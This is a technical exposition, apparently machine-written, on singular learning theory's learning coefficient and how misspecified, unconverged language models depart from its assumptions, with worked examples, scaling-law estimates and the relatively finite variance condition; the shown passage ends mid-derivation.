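# Learning coefficients for misspecified and unconverged neural networks

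## What a learning coefficient measures and what the theory assumes

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for singular models, such as neural networks, whose parameters no amount of data can uniquely determine. The statistician Sumio Watanabe has developed the theory since around 2000 using algebraic geometry. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures a model's complexity relative to the data it is fitted to. For the models in statistics textbooks, λ is half the number of parameters, but for singular models it is smaller.

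Parameter count is a poor measure of how much a trained network has learned, and the learning coefficient λ is a natural candidate to replace it. λ is also used in arguments about which of several possible solutions training will find. The theorems behind both uses describe a model at its optimum, in the limit of unlimited data, but large networks stop training well short of that.

### Models, losses and the posterior

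A parametric model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each setting w of d real numbers. In a neural network w is the list of weights. The data come from an unknown distribution q(x). The population loss

L(w) = −E[log p(x|w)]

is the average surprise of the model at fresh data from q, and the empirical loss L_n(w) is the same average over the n samples in hand.

The population loss is L(w) = S + KL(q‖p_w), where S is the entropy of the data distribution q and does not depend on w. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(q(x)/p(x|w)) over data drawn from q. It is zero when q and p_w coincide and positive otherwise. If some w brings it to zero, q is realizable by the model; otherwise the model is misspecified, and even the best w leaves a positive divergence. The excess loss of w is K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀), where w₀ is a parameter with the lowest loss.

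A Bayesian starts from a prior density φ(w) and, after seeing the data, holds a posterior density proportional to φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)). The constant that makes the posterior integrate to one is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Minus its logarithm is the free energy:

F_n = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)) dw.

A low free energy means that the model as a whole, prior included, predicted the data well.

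Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, calls the situation regular if w₀ is unique and the Hessian of L at w₀ (the matrix of second derivatives) has only positive eigenvalues, and singular otherwise. Near a regular optimum, the loss is approximately quadratic and the posterior approaches a Gaussian centered near the optimum.

A Gaussian approximation fails even for a network with one hidden unit. Suppose the network computes b·tanh(ax) and the true output is zero for every x, plus Gaussian noise. The network then matches the true function exactly whenever a = 0 or b = 0. These optimal parameters form a cross in the plane, which no Gaussian can approximate well, and near its centre the excess loss is proportional to a²b². Larger networks have many such redundancies, because a unit's incoming weights have no effect on the output when its outgoing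 weight is zero.

### Volume near the optimum

Let V(ε) be the volume of parameters whose excess loss is below ε. As ε goes to zero this volume shrinks, and λ is the exponent at which it does so:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The whole number m is the multiplicity. It is usually a minor correction, and when m = 1 the logarithm disappears.

Three losses in two parameters, each ranging from −1 to 1, show what the exponent picks up.

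- K = w₁² + w₂². The low-loss set is a disc of radius √ε with area πε, so λ = 1.
- K = w₁², with w₂ free. The set is a strip of width 2√ε and length 2. Its area is 4ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- K = w₁⁴ + w₂⁴. The set is a rounded square whose sides scale as ε^(1/4). Its area is about 3.7ε^(1/2), so again λ = 1/2.

At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of 0.0003, the strip 0.04 and the rounded square 0.037. The strip and the rounded square have the same λ and nearly the same area, although one parameter has no effect in the strip's model and both parameters have a small effect in the rounded square's.

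The general pattern follows from a rule in Watanabe's review that coefficients add when the excess loss is a sum of terms in separate variables. A direction in which the loss rises quadratically contributes 1/2, a quartic direction contributes 1/4, and a direction in which the loss stays constant contributes nothing. So λ counts the constrained directions, with less weight for those in which the loss is flatter near the minimum. If the excess loss is instead a product of terms in separate variables, its coefficient is the smallest of theirs. In the cross-shaped example a²b², both factors have coefficient 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Its low-loss area on the same square is 4ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log 1/ε).

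λ does not measure curvature. Replacing the bowl with 100w₁² + w₂² turns the disc into an ellipse with a tenth of the area, but the area still shrinks in proportion to ε, so λ is still 1. The extra steepness changes only the constant c. The quartic example has zero curvature at its minimum but a positive λ.

λ describes the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, and that limiting behavior may begin only at losses far too small to matter in practice. For K = w₁² + 0.000001·w₂², the coefficient is 1, as for the round bowl. But at tolerances above a millionth, the low-loss set is practically the strip, and the exponent measured there would be 1/2.

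For less convenient losses, the standard method is resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It supplies new coordinates u in which the excess loss is locally a product of powers u_j^(2k_j) and the volume element gains factors u_j^(h_j). Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and all local charts, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one chart that attain it. Because h_j and k_j are integers, λ is always rational. In the quartic example, substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the loss into u⁴(1 + v⁴) and gives the volume element a factor u, so λ = (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, as before.

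Finding such coordinates for a real model is very hard. Mathematicians have exact values of λ for some families, including deep linear networks (networks without nonlinearities), several mixture models and restricted Boltzmann machines. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the first algorithm guaranteed to finish for every polynomial loss in two parameters. It also finds that λ can fall as layers are added to polynomial networks that reuse the same weights in each layer. Large networks can have billions of parameters, and for them the only practical option is to estimate λ by sampling.

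### Fit against complexity

The step from volume to Bayesian statistics takes one integral. Take the factor exp(−nL_n(w₀)) out of the marginal likelihood and ignore sampling noise. What remains is the integral of exp(−nK(w)) over the prior. The integrand is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and negligible where K is far above it, so the integral is roughly V(1/n), which is n^(−λ) up to logarithms. Minus the logarithm of that is λ log n. Watanabe's theorem makes this precise, noise included:

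F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

In the regular case, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the leading terms are those of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the usual way to penalize parameter count.

Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, checked the formula on a case small enough to solve exactly. The data are a table of 132 schizophrenic patients, sorted by recovery time and by how often relatives visited, and the model has nine parameters. The exact log marginal likelihood is −273.19. BIC uses half the parameter count, 9/2, in place of the learning coefficient λ and gives −280.80. Using the actual value, λ = 7/2, improves the approximation to −275.92. Even in this small case, the model cannot produce the observed table exactly, so Lin computed λ at the maximum-likelihood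 distribution, as if that had generated the data.

The second formula concerns prediction. Let G_n be the loss on fresh data when the predictions are an average over the posterior. Then

E[G_n] = L(w₀) + λ/n + smaller terms.

It follows from the first formula, because the expected loss on the next sample equals the rise in expected free energy from n to n + 1, and λ log(n+1) − λ log n is about λ/n. The expected training loss is 2ν/n below E[G_n], where ν is a second constant called the singular fluctuation.

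Both formulas balance fit against complexity. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, divides the parameter space into regions, each with its own lowest loss L(w_k) and learning coefficient λ_k. To leading order, the free energy of the whole parameter space is the smallest value of nL(w_k) + λ_k log n, and nearly all the posterior mass is in the region with that value. Because the first term grows much faster with n than the second, a simple region with mediocre fit can contain most of the posterior mass when there is little data, but the mass jumps to a better-fitting, more complex region as data increases.

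Suppose, for illustration, that region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A and a learning coefficient 50 higher. At 10,000 samples, B's better fit lowers its free energy by 100 relative to A's, but its complexity raises it by about 460, so the posterior favors A. The posterior starts to favor B at around 55,000 samples. But B predicts better once 50/n falls below 0.01, at n = 5,000, so between those two sample sizes the posterior favors the region that predicts worse. Watanabe makes the general point that the region with the lowest free energy need not be the one with the lowest generalization error.

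When two regions fit equally well, the preference between them depends only on λ, and the odds in favour of the region with the lower λ grow as a power of n. *Patterning* (2026) calls this internal model selection, and most claims that learning favours simple solutions are based on it.

Everything above is about Bayesian posteriors. Watanabe derives a larger excess loss for a single maximum-likelihood parameter in a singular model. Ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent is neither Bayesian inference nor maximum-likelihood estimation.

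### The local learning coefficient

A trained network occupies one place in parameter space, so a coefficient for the whole space is of limited use. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) therefore apply the volume definition to a small region. Let v be a local minimum of the population loss L, and take a closed ball around v in which no parameter has a loss below L(v). Let V(ε) be the volume of parameters w in the ball with L(w) − L(v) < ε. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ(v), is the exponent of ε in the rate at which V(ε) shrinks as ε approaches zero. When m = 1, it is the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss set each time ε halves.

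The global λ is the smallest local coefficient over all the global optima. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives an example in which the local coefficients differ. Its one-unit polynomial network computes b·a^r·x^r, with r at least 2. If the target is the zero function, the optima again form a cross. On the arm where b = 0, the local coefficient is 1/2. On the arm where a = 0, the loss rises only as a^(2r), so the coefficient is 1/(2r), which is the global value. For any other target the network can reach, λ is 1/2, so the same architecture has different coefficients for different data.

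The learning coefficient λ also depends on which optimum one examines. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) starts from an earlier formula that covers only the smooth points of the set of optima. That formula gives a valid upper bound on λ, but in some cases the bound is far above the known value, so the paper also examines the singular points.

One advantage of the LLC over Hessian-based measures of sharpness is that it is unaffected by a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Such a change multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants, which cannot alter the exponent. Lau and colleagues note that this invariance holds only in the limit as ε goes to zero, because the volume at any fixed ε does change.

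Lau and colleagues also warn against treating the LLC as a general measure of simplicity. In their counterexample, a model has one parameter between 0 and 1, f = w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/2 if the true function is f₁ and 1/16 if it is f₂. The lookup table therefore counts as simpler by this measure, because of how the model encodes it. They consider the example contrived and suspect that the LLC tracks simplicity better in real networks, but leave the question to future work.

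### Bounds from the rank of the Hessian

The Hessian does not determine λ, but it does confine it. Let r be the rank of the Hessian at an optimum inside the parameter space, where the prior is positive. Then the local coefficient there satisfies

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ (d + r)/4.

Both bounds follow from a change of variables that turns the excess loss into a sum of r squares plus a non-negative function of the other d − r coordinates. Removing that function can only enlarge the low-loss set, which gives the lower bound. The function has no quadratic part by construction and no cubic part because the point is a minimum. It therefore rises at most like a fourth power, so each of the d − r directions adds at most 1/4 to the learning coefficient. Lin proved the upper bound in 2010 for losses comparable to a sum of squares.

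| Excess loss (d = 2) | Rank r | Lower bound | λ at the origin | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The second and third rows have the same Hessian but different coefficients. Lin gives the third in a tilted form, (x + y)² + y⁴, whose coefficient is 3/4. Dropping y⁴ because it seems negligible beside the squared term gives 1/2 instead.

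The bounds are loose for neural networks. Watanabe observes that the Hessian of a trained deep network usually has a rank r far below the number of parameters d. If r is one per cent of d, the lower bound is 0.005d and the upper bound is about 0.25d, fifty times larger. Graziani's version for polynomial networks tightens the upper bound by subtracting from d the dimensions along which exact symmetries move the weights without changing the function, since those directions contribute nothing to λ. Graziani also shows that the lower bound is exact, with λ = k/2, if the map from weights to functions has the same rank k near every optimum.

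### The assumptions

Lau and colleagues stress that the standard conditions, listed below, are sufficient but not necessary, and that many of the results still hold when one or another is relaxed.

- **Independent samples.** The n data points are independent draws from a single distribution q. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues describe the extension beyond this case as an open research direction.
- **A fixed model and unlimited data.** The number of parameters d stays constant while n goes to infinity. The formulas are the leading terms of an expansion, and they do not say how large n must be for a given network.
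- **An analytic loss.** Near every parameter, L equals its own Taylor series. Hironaka's theorem needs this, and the volume law rests on Hironaka's theorem.
- **A compact parameter space.** The weights range over a closed and bounded set. Otherwise low-loss parameters could run off to infinity and add volume there. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026) imposes conditions for exactly this purpose, so that the local singularities alone settle the global λ.
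- **An optimum.** Some w₀ inside the space attains the lowest loss, and the prior is positive there. Every quantity above measures loss from that point. The LLC needs a local minimum in the same role.
- **Realizability, or a substitute for it.** If the model contains q, the theorems hold under the other conditions. If it does not, they need a further condition called relatively finite variance, which limits how noisy the comparison between parameters can be near the optimum. Regular models satisfy it automatically, but misspecified singular models in general do not.

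## How trained networks depart from the assumptions

A large language model breaks most of the standard conditions, in at least four ways that have different causes. The model may be misspecified. Training may be approaching a local optimum that is not global. The parameters may not be at a stationary point, where the gradient of the loss is zero. And n may be too small, relative to the number of parameters, for the asymptotic formulas to apply.

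### Each departure on its own

Misspecification alone does not leave the learning coefficient λ undefined. Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, defines λ using the excess over the lowest loss the model can reach, whether or not the model is realizable. For example, suppose the model is a Gaussian with unknown mean w and variance 1, while the data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. The best parameter, w = 0, leaves a KL divergence of 0.81 nats that no amount of data or training removes. The excess loss is still w²/2, so training finds the minimum easily and λ = 1/2. In singular models, misspecification can change how fast the loss approaches its limit.

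Training a realizable model can end at a local optimum that does not match the data. Suppose the data have mean 0 and variance 1, and the model's mean is g(w) = w³ − 3w + 3. The model matches the data at w ≈ −2.10, so it is realizable. But g has a local minimum of 1 at w = 1, and gradient descent with small steps converges there from any start above −1. The excess loss at w = 1 is 1/2. The local learning coefficient is well defined there, but no nearby parameter matches the data, so applying a theorem only to that neighbourhood raises the same difficulties as in a misspecified model.

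Stopping training early can violate the assumptions in an even simpler model. With the same data and a model whose mean is w, gradient descent on the population loss from w = 1 with step size 0.1 reaches w = 0.35 after ten steps. The gradient there is also 0.35, and the excess loss is 0.06. The model is realizable, the loss has one minimum, and there is no sampling error. The definition of the LLC still fails at this stopping point, v, because slightly smaller values of w have lower loss, so the volume of parameters with L(w) − L(v) < ε does not shrink to zero with ε.

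The earlier example w₁² + 0.000001·w₂² isolates the sample-size problem. Suppose the network is exactly at the global minimum of a realizable model, with a uniform prior on the square from −1 to 1. In the free energy's λ log n term, w₂ contributes ½ log n, which is 4.6 nats at 10,000 samples. The exact integral, without sampling noise, gives only 0.003 nats, because 10,000 samples barely constrain w₂. The contribution from w₂ grows at the asymptotic rate of ½ log n only when n is well above a million.

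### Misspecification and stopping short in the scaling laws

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's final loss from its size and its data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). E is the loss of an ideal predictor. The model-size term, A/N^α, is the gap between that predictor and the best possible transformer with N parameters. The data term, B/D^β, is the gap between the best transformer and the one that a single pass over D tokens produces. In the notation of singular learning theory, E is the entropy S, the model-size term is the KL divergence remaining at w₀, and the data term is the excess loss K(w) of the trained network.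 The model-size term therefore measures misspecification, and the data term measures how far short of the optimum training stops. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same decomposition to language models that generate text by diffusion.

The original constants were off because the optimizer that fitted the curve had itself stopped before converging. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, discovered this when they reconstructed the data and refitted the formula. Their constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

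- model-size term: 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 ≈ 0.082 nats per token
- data term: 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 ≈ 0.075 nats per token.

The original constants give 0.085 and 0.142, so the correction roughly halves the estimated cost of stopping short.

The two terms are nearly equal because compute-optimal training balances model size against data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget, a 1% larger model can be trained on about 1% fewer tokens. At the best split, shifting compute in either direction doesn't reduce the loss, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Since α and β are close, stopping short adds about as much loss as misspecification. The earlier *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reached a similar conclusion with a different formula. It recommends stopping at about 10% above the converged loss, whereas researchers typically aimed for about 2%. It estimates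 that stopping early reaches the same loss with 65% less compute, using a model 2.7 times larger and 7.7 times fewer updates.

The balance shifts when developers choose other sizes. The table applies the same constants to Chinchilla, GPT-3 and OPEN-1B, a small open model trained for far longer than the compute-optimal rule suggests (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, *OPEN-1B*, 2026). The constants come from the data behind Chinchilla, so the other two rows are only rough estimates. The last column is d/(2n), the largest possible value of λ/n, counting each token as one sample.

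| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Model-size term | Data term | d/(2n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 0.292 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| OPEN-1B | 1.61 billion | 400 billion | 0.303 | 0.119 | 0.002 |

These numbers depend on the formula. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, show that extra data lowers the loss more in a larger model, an interaction that a sum of separate terms for model size and data cannot represent. They raise the sum A/N^α + B/D^β to a fitted power k. On their own grid of training runs, this improves the predictions and moves the estimated floor E from 1.75 to 1.14. This 0.6-nat drop is almost four times Chinchilla's two excess terms combined. None of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the measurements determine the total loss but not how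 much of it is the floor. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the floor moves only from 1.91 to 1.85.

If training always ended in an inferior basin, and more data did not help it escape, the resulting loss would not fall with D. Any fitted formula would then include that loss in the model-size term or in E. The model-size term is therefore better read as the loss that more training of the same kind would not remove. Misspecification probably accounts for most of that loss, but need not account for all of it.

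### The end of pretraining

OPEN-1B provides unusually direct evidence on whether a network has converged when training stops, because Donaghy and colleagues published a checkpoint every 100 steps. The loss on a fixed set of held-out text was 2.63 after 200 billion tokens, 2.60 after 300 billion and 2.58 at the end, after 400 billion. It fell at every milestone they list, and they could not identify a level at which it would settle. Training ended because the run had used all its planned tokens.

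The median gradient norm in that run after warm-up was 0.128. This is weaker evidence of non-convergence than it seems, because Donaghy and colleagues measured the gradient on one batch at a time, and sampling noise would keep the norm of a batch gradient above zero even at an exact minimum.

Gradient norms do not reliably shrink during training. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025), the gradient norm of a 120-million-parameter language model more than doubled towards the end of the run. The paper attributes the rise to weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. In layers followed by normalization, weight decay and the learning rate together set the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm, so the gradient grows as the schedule lowers the learning rate. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that norms rose for most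 optimizers under the common cosine and linear schedules, and were flatter when the learning rate stayed constant until the last fifth of training. In *ScheduleFree+* (2026), the norm more than doubled with a weight decay of 0.05 but was steadier with 0.002. Because the gradient norm depends on the training settings as well as the distance from an optimum, the falling held-out loss is much better evidence that training stopped before reaching an optimum.

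Longer training does not necessarily bring the weights to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and a flat loss curve does not prove that they have reached one. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that the weights of an image classifier (ResNet101) and a language model (TransformerXL) did not settle at such points, although the training loss levelled off.

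Weight decay can leave the penalized loss with no stationary points. A normalization layer rescales its input, so multiplying the weights just before it by a positive constant leaves the network's output unchanged. Shrinking those weights reduces the weight-decay penalty without changing the predictions, so wherever they are non-zero, the penalized loss has a non-zero gradient. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves a result of this kind. In practice, normalization layers include a small constant to prevent division by zero, and stationary points do appear once the weights are about as small as that constant, but the loss there is extremely sharply curved. L itself could still have stationary points, but training with weight decay minimizes the penalized loss rather than L.

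The case that language models also miss the global optimum is weaker, since nobody can locate that optimum to compare. It rests on the lack of a general guarantee that training reaches the optimum. *Global Convergence in Training Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) proves that an idealized, continuous form of gradient descent gets close to the global minimum of the training loss, but only for sufficiently wide and deep transformers with weak weight decay, and under further assumptions about how the parameters evolve. For a simpler class of networks, *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks* (2022) finds that gradient descent avoids the bad local minima with high probability and arrives at good points that are still not optimal. It would be surprising if a finite language model did better than that, but this is only an inference.

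### Too few tokens for the leading term

Language models are far from the limit of unlimited data. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 on fewer than two. Muta and Imaizumi note in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) that the Hessians of neural networks often have many positive eigenvalues very close to zero. Each of these eigenvalues corresponds to a direction like w₂ in the example above, which counts towards λ even though a realistic amount of data may hardly constrain it.

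A rough check against scaling laws shows that λ/n, taken at face value, does not describe the remaining reducible loss of language models. If the leading-term formula applied, the excess loss of Bayesian predictions would be about λ/n, which cannot exceed d/(2n). Chinchilla's data term is three times that limit, and OPEN-1B's is about sixty times. The fitted data term also shrinks too slowly, falling by only 22% when D doubles, whereas λ/n halves when n doubles. These discrepancies could come from directions that become constrained one after another as data accumulate, unfinished optimization, the slower rates possible under misspecification, or the dependence between neighbouring tokens.

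### Gradient descent and the posterior

A fifth gap would remain even if the model were realizable and trained to its global optimum on ample data. The theorems describe a posterior, while training produces a single point that depends on the initialization.

In the model with mean g(w), with n = 100 samples, the region around w = 1 has an expected log-likelihood 50 nats below that of the region around w = −2.10. The posterior therefore puts almost no probability near w = 1, and more data reduce it further. Gradient descent from w = 2 nevertheless ends near w = 1, however large n is. The noise in stochastic gradients acts somewhat like a temperature and can carry a network over small barriers, but training still does not sample from the posterior.

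### Bounds without a posterior

Muta and Imaizumi try to close this fifth gap by connecting the LLC to quantities defined without Bayesian inference. Their first theorem is the lower bound r/2 ≤ λ, where r is again the rank of the Hessian. The bound concerns only the shape of the population loss. It requires an analytic loss and a local minimum, but not realizability or a global optimum.

Their second theorem concerns covering numbers, a standard tool for bounding how much a model can overfit. Take all parameters within a distance δ of a global minimum w₀. Each one assigns a loss to every possible data point and so defines a loss function. The covering number at resolution τ is the smallest number of functions such that every function in this set is within τ of one of them on all data points. Muta and Imaizumi prove that it is at most

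(1 + 2L/(τ − ρ))^(2λ(w₀)) for every τ > ρ,

where L here is a constant that limits how fast the losses change and ρ is proportional to δ². The number of parameters does not appear in the exponent.

The proof separates the r directions in which the population loss curves upwards from the d − r flat ones. Along a flat direction, the gradient at w₀ is zero for every data point, not just on average, so a step of length δ changes the loss on any data point by order δ². The margin ρ allows for these changes, so only the r curved directions need to be covered.

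For the log-likelihood loss, realizability makes the covariance of the individual gradients equal to the Hessian, so a direction with no curvature has no gradient variation either. In a misspecified model, the gradients of individual data points along a flat direction can be nonzero and cancel only on average, so the flat directions would need covering too.

The proof first derives a bound with r, the rank of the Hessian, in the exponent, then replaces r with the larger 2λ. The theorem therefore makes no use of λ's sensitivity to quartic and higher terms, which the Hessian does not capture. In one of the paper's examples, a linear model with a bottleneck, 2λ is 14 and r is 12, so the bound with r would be tighter.

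From the covering number they derive a bound on generalization. With high probability, the population loss of every parameter in the ball exceeds its empirical loss by at most

96√(2λ(w₀)LB/n) + Cδ² + η,

where B is the largest possible loss in the ball, C is a constant and η is a margin that sets the probability. The bound holds for any learned parameter inside the ball, however the training algorithm found it, and that parameter need not be stationary. But the constants are large. If L and B are equal, the first term alone exceeds B until n is about 18,000 times λ. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, λ would have to be around a thousandth of the parameter count before the bound said anything.

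The covering and generalization bounds both assume realizability and evaluate λ at a global minimum. The theorem guarantees that a suitable δ exists, but for a language model nobody knows w₀ or can check whether the trained weights lie within δ of it. Muta and Imaizumi tested only parameters they had constructed to be exact global minima. In small networks with the smooth GELU activation, the estimated 2λ roughly bounded the number of large Hessian eigenvalues. With ReLU, which is not analytic, the results did not clearly support the theorem. Muta and Imaizumi leave ReLU networks, and complexity bounds around minima that are only local, to future work.

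## When no setting of the parameters matches the data

The learning coefficient λ is still defined under misspecification, and the volume law and the bounds from the rank of the Hessian still hold. The formulas that connect λ to the free energy and to prediction may fail, because they describe finite samples and require the sampling noise in the loss to shrink quickly enough near the optimum.

### The variance condition

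For a data point x, the log-likelihood ratio

f(x,w) = log(p(x|w₀)/p(x|w))

measures how much better the optimum w₀ predicts x than w does. Its mean over the data distribution q is the excess loss K(w). Over n samples, the ratios add up to nK(w) plus a random error of about √n times the standard deviation of f. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, requires a constant c > 0 such that every w with small enough K(w) satisfies

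E[f(x,w)] ≥ c·E[f(x,w)²].

This condition is called relatively finite variance. The variance of f cannot exceed its second moment, so near the optimum the variance is at most 1/c times the mean of f.

Watanabe (2018), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, gives another form of the condition, which he calls renormalizability. For some constant A > 0, every w whose distribution is close enough to that of w₀ must satisfy

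L(w) − L(w₀) ≥ A·KL(p_w₀‖p_w).

The left side is the increase in loss from moving from w₀ to w, measured on real data. The right side is a behavioural divergence, which compares the model's predictions at w with those at w₀. A model therefore violates the condition if its predictions can change appreciably with almost no increase in loss. The two forms agree up to constants if only one distribution attains the lowest loss, f is bounded, and q and p_w₀ stay within a fixed factor of each other.

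Realizable models satisfy the condition because probabilities sum to one. If q equals p_w₀, then E[exp(−f)] is the integral of p_w, which is 1. So E[f] = E[f + exp(−f) − 1], which for small f is about half of E[f²], making the constant c about 1/2. Under misspecification, E[exp(−f)] need not equal 1, and the mean of f then has no guaranteed relation to its variance.

The earlier Gaussian model, with variance 1 for data of variance 4, is a mild case. Here f = w²/2 − wx has mean w²/2 and variance 4w². The condition still holds, but c falls to about 1/8.

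### Where the proof uses it

Hironaka's theorem gives coordinates u in which the excess loss K, the average of f over the data, is a product of powers u_j^(2k_j), written u^(2k). For an individual data point, f could still be a complicated function of u.

The variance condition closes this gap. It gives E[f²] ≤ u^(2k)/c, so f must shrink at least as fast as u^k near the optimum. Because f is analytic, it must then contain u^k as a factor:

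f(x,u) = a(x,u)·u^k,

where a(x,u) is analytic and stays finite at the optimum itself. Adding up the n samples gives

n(L_n(w) − L_n(w₀)) = n·u^(2k) − √n·u^k·ξ_n(u).

Here ξ_n(u) is the sampling noise in a(x,u), scaled so that it converges to a Gaussian process, a random function with normally distributed values.

Substituting s = √n·u^k turns the right side into s² − s·ξ_n, which depends on n only through the noise term ξ_n as it converges to its limit. At every sample size, signal and noise are therefore both of order one where K is about 1/n. The volume of that region gives the λ log n term, and the noise affects only the bounded remainder. The name "renormalizable" comes from this rescaling. If f contained only a lower power of u, f/u^k would diverge at the optimum, and the argument would fail because the noise would be much larger than the signal where K is about 1/n.

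### When it holds and when it can fail

A regular model satisfies the condition even when it is misspecified, because the excess loss and the variance of f are both quadratic near the optimum and their ratio stays bounded. Only models that are both misspecified and singular can violate it, but not all of them do.

Redundant parameters do not by themselves violate the condition. If we replace the mean w in the Gaussian example with a product ab, the model becomes singular as well as misspecified. The condition still holds with c near 1/8, because it depends on the parameters only through the distributions they produce. The free energy formula therefore applies, with λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

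Flat directions cause a problem when individual data points still have nonzero gradients along them, a case Muta and Imaizumi excluded by assuming realizability. At a distance t in such a direction, the variance of f grows as t² but the excess loss grows at most as t⁴, so the ratio of the variance to the excess loss has no upper bound as t goes to zero.

A local minimum that is not global needs the same check, even in a realizable model. The earlier model with mean w³ − 3w + 3 passes the check at its non-global minimum, w = 1, because near that point the variance of f is about 9(w − 1)⁴, much smaller than the excess loss of about 3(w − 1)².

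### A Gaussian whose mean follows a curve

Watanabe gives a violation with a single parameter. The data are points (x, y) from a standard normal distribution centred on the origin. The model is a normal distribution with the correct variance, but its mean must lie on the curve

(a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)).

The squared distance from the origin to this mean is 1 + a⁴, so the KL divergence from the data to the model is (1 + a⁴)/2. The best parameter is a = 0, which puts the mean at (0, 1) and leaves a divergence of half a nat that more data cannot reduce. The excess loss is a⁴/2, so λ = 1/4.

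Near a = 0, the curve almost coincides with the unit circle around the origin. Moving the mean along the curve barely changes its distance from the centre of the data but changes the predictions. The divergence between the model at 0 and the model at a is about a²/2, which is much larger than a⁴/2 when a is small, so no constant A can satisfy the condition.

The rates follow from balancing signal against noise. To leading order, the total log-likelihood ratio over n samples is

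n·a⁴/2 − √n·a·ξ,

where ξ is a standard normal variable that depends on the sample. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2n·a³ = √n·ξ, so the best fit to the sample is

a* = (ξ/(2√n))^(1/3).

The best fit is therefore a distance of order n^(−1/6) from the optimum, and its excess loss, a*⁴/2, is of order n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n. With a million samples and ξ = 1, a* is about 0.08 and the excess loss is about 0.00002, or twenty times 1/n.

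The excess loss averaged over ξ is about 0.165·n^(−2/3). A typical draw from the posterior has the same excess loss to leading order. The published constant gives 0.415 instead of 0.165 because it omits a factor of 2^(−4/3).

Averaging predictions over the posterior gives a lower expected loss than using the best single parameter. The posterior spreads along the curve on either side of a*, and averaging Gaussians along a curved arc pulls the mean prediction inside the arc, towards the origin. This lowers the expected loss by about 0.33·n^(−2/3), twice the amount that variation along the curve adds. The net expected loss is 0.165·n^(−2/3) below that of the best single parameter. The standard formula would put it λ/n above, so both the size and the sign of the difference are wrong.

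The expected free energy also gains a term of −0.49·n^(1/3). At a million samples, this term is −49 nats, while λ log n is only 3.5. The coefficient of log n changes from λ = 1/4 to 1/3 because the posterior's width around a* shrinks as n^(−1/3).

An exact violation requires the centre of the data to be in exactly the right place, but a near miss is hard to distinguish from one until n is large. Moving the centre a distance δ towards the curve adds a term δa²/2 to the excess loss, which makes the model regular. This term matters only once n reaches about δ^(−3), which is a million samples for δ = 0.01. Moving the centre the same distance away from the curve instead makes a = 0 a local maximum of the loss, between two equally good optima near a = ±√(δ/2).

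### Different optima with the same loss

*Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) analyses ties of this kind, in which two parameters have the same population loss but predict differently. The log-likelihood ratio between them has mean zero and positive variance, so the relatively finite variance condition fails.

Let σ be the standard deviation of that ratio on one data point. On n samples, one optimum leads the other by a random amount with standard deviation σ√n, and the posterior concentrates on the leader. The expected free energy becomes

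E[F_n] = nL(w₀) − μ√n + λ̂ log n + smaller terms.

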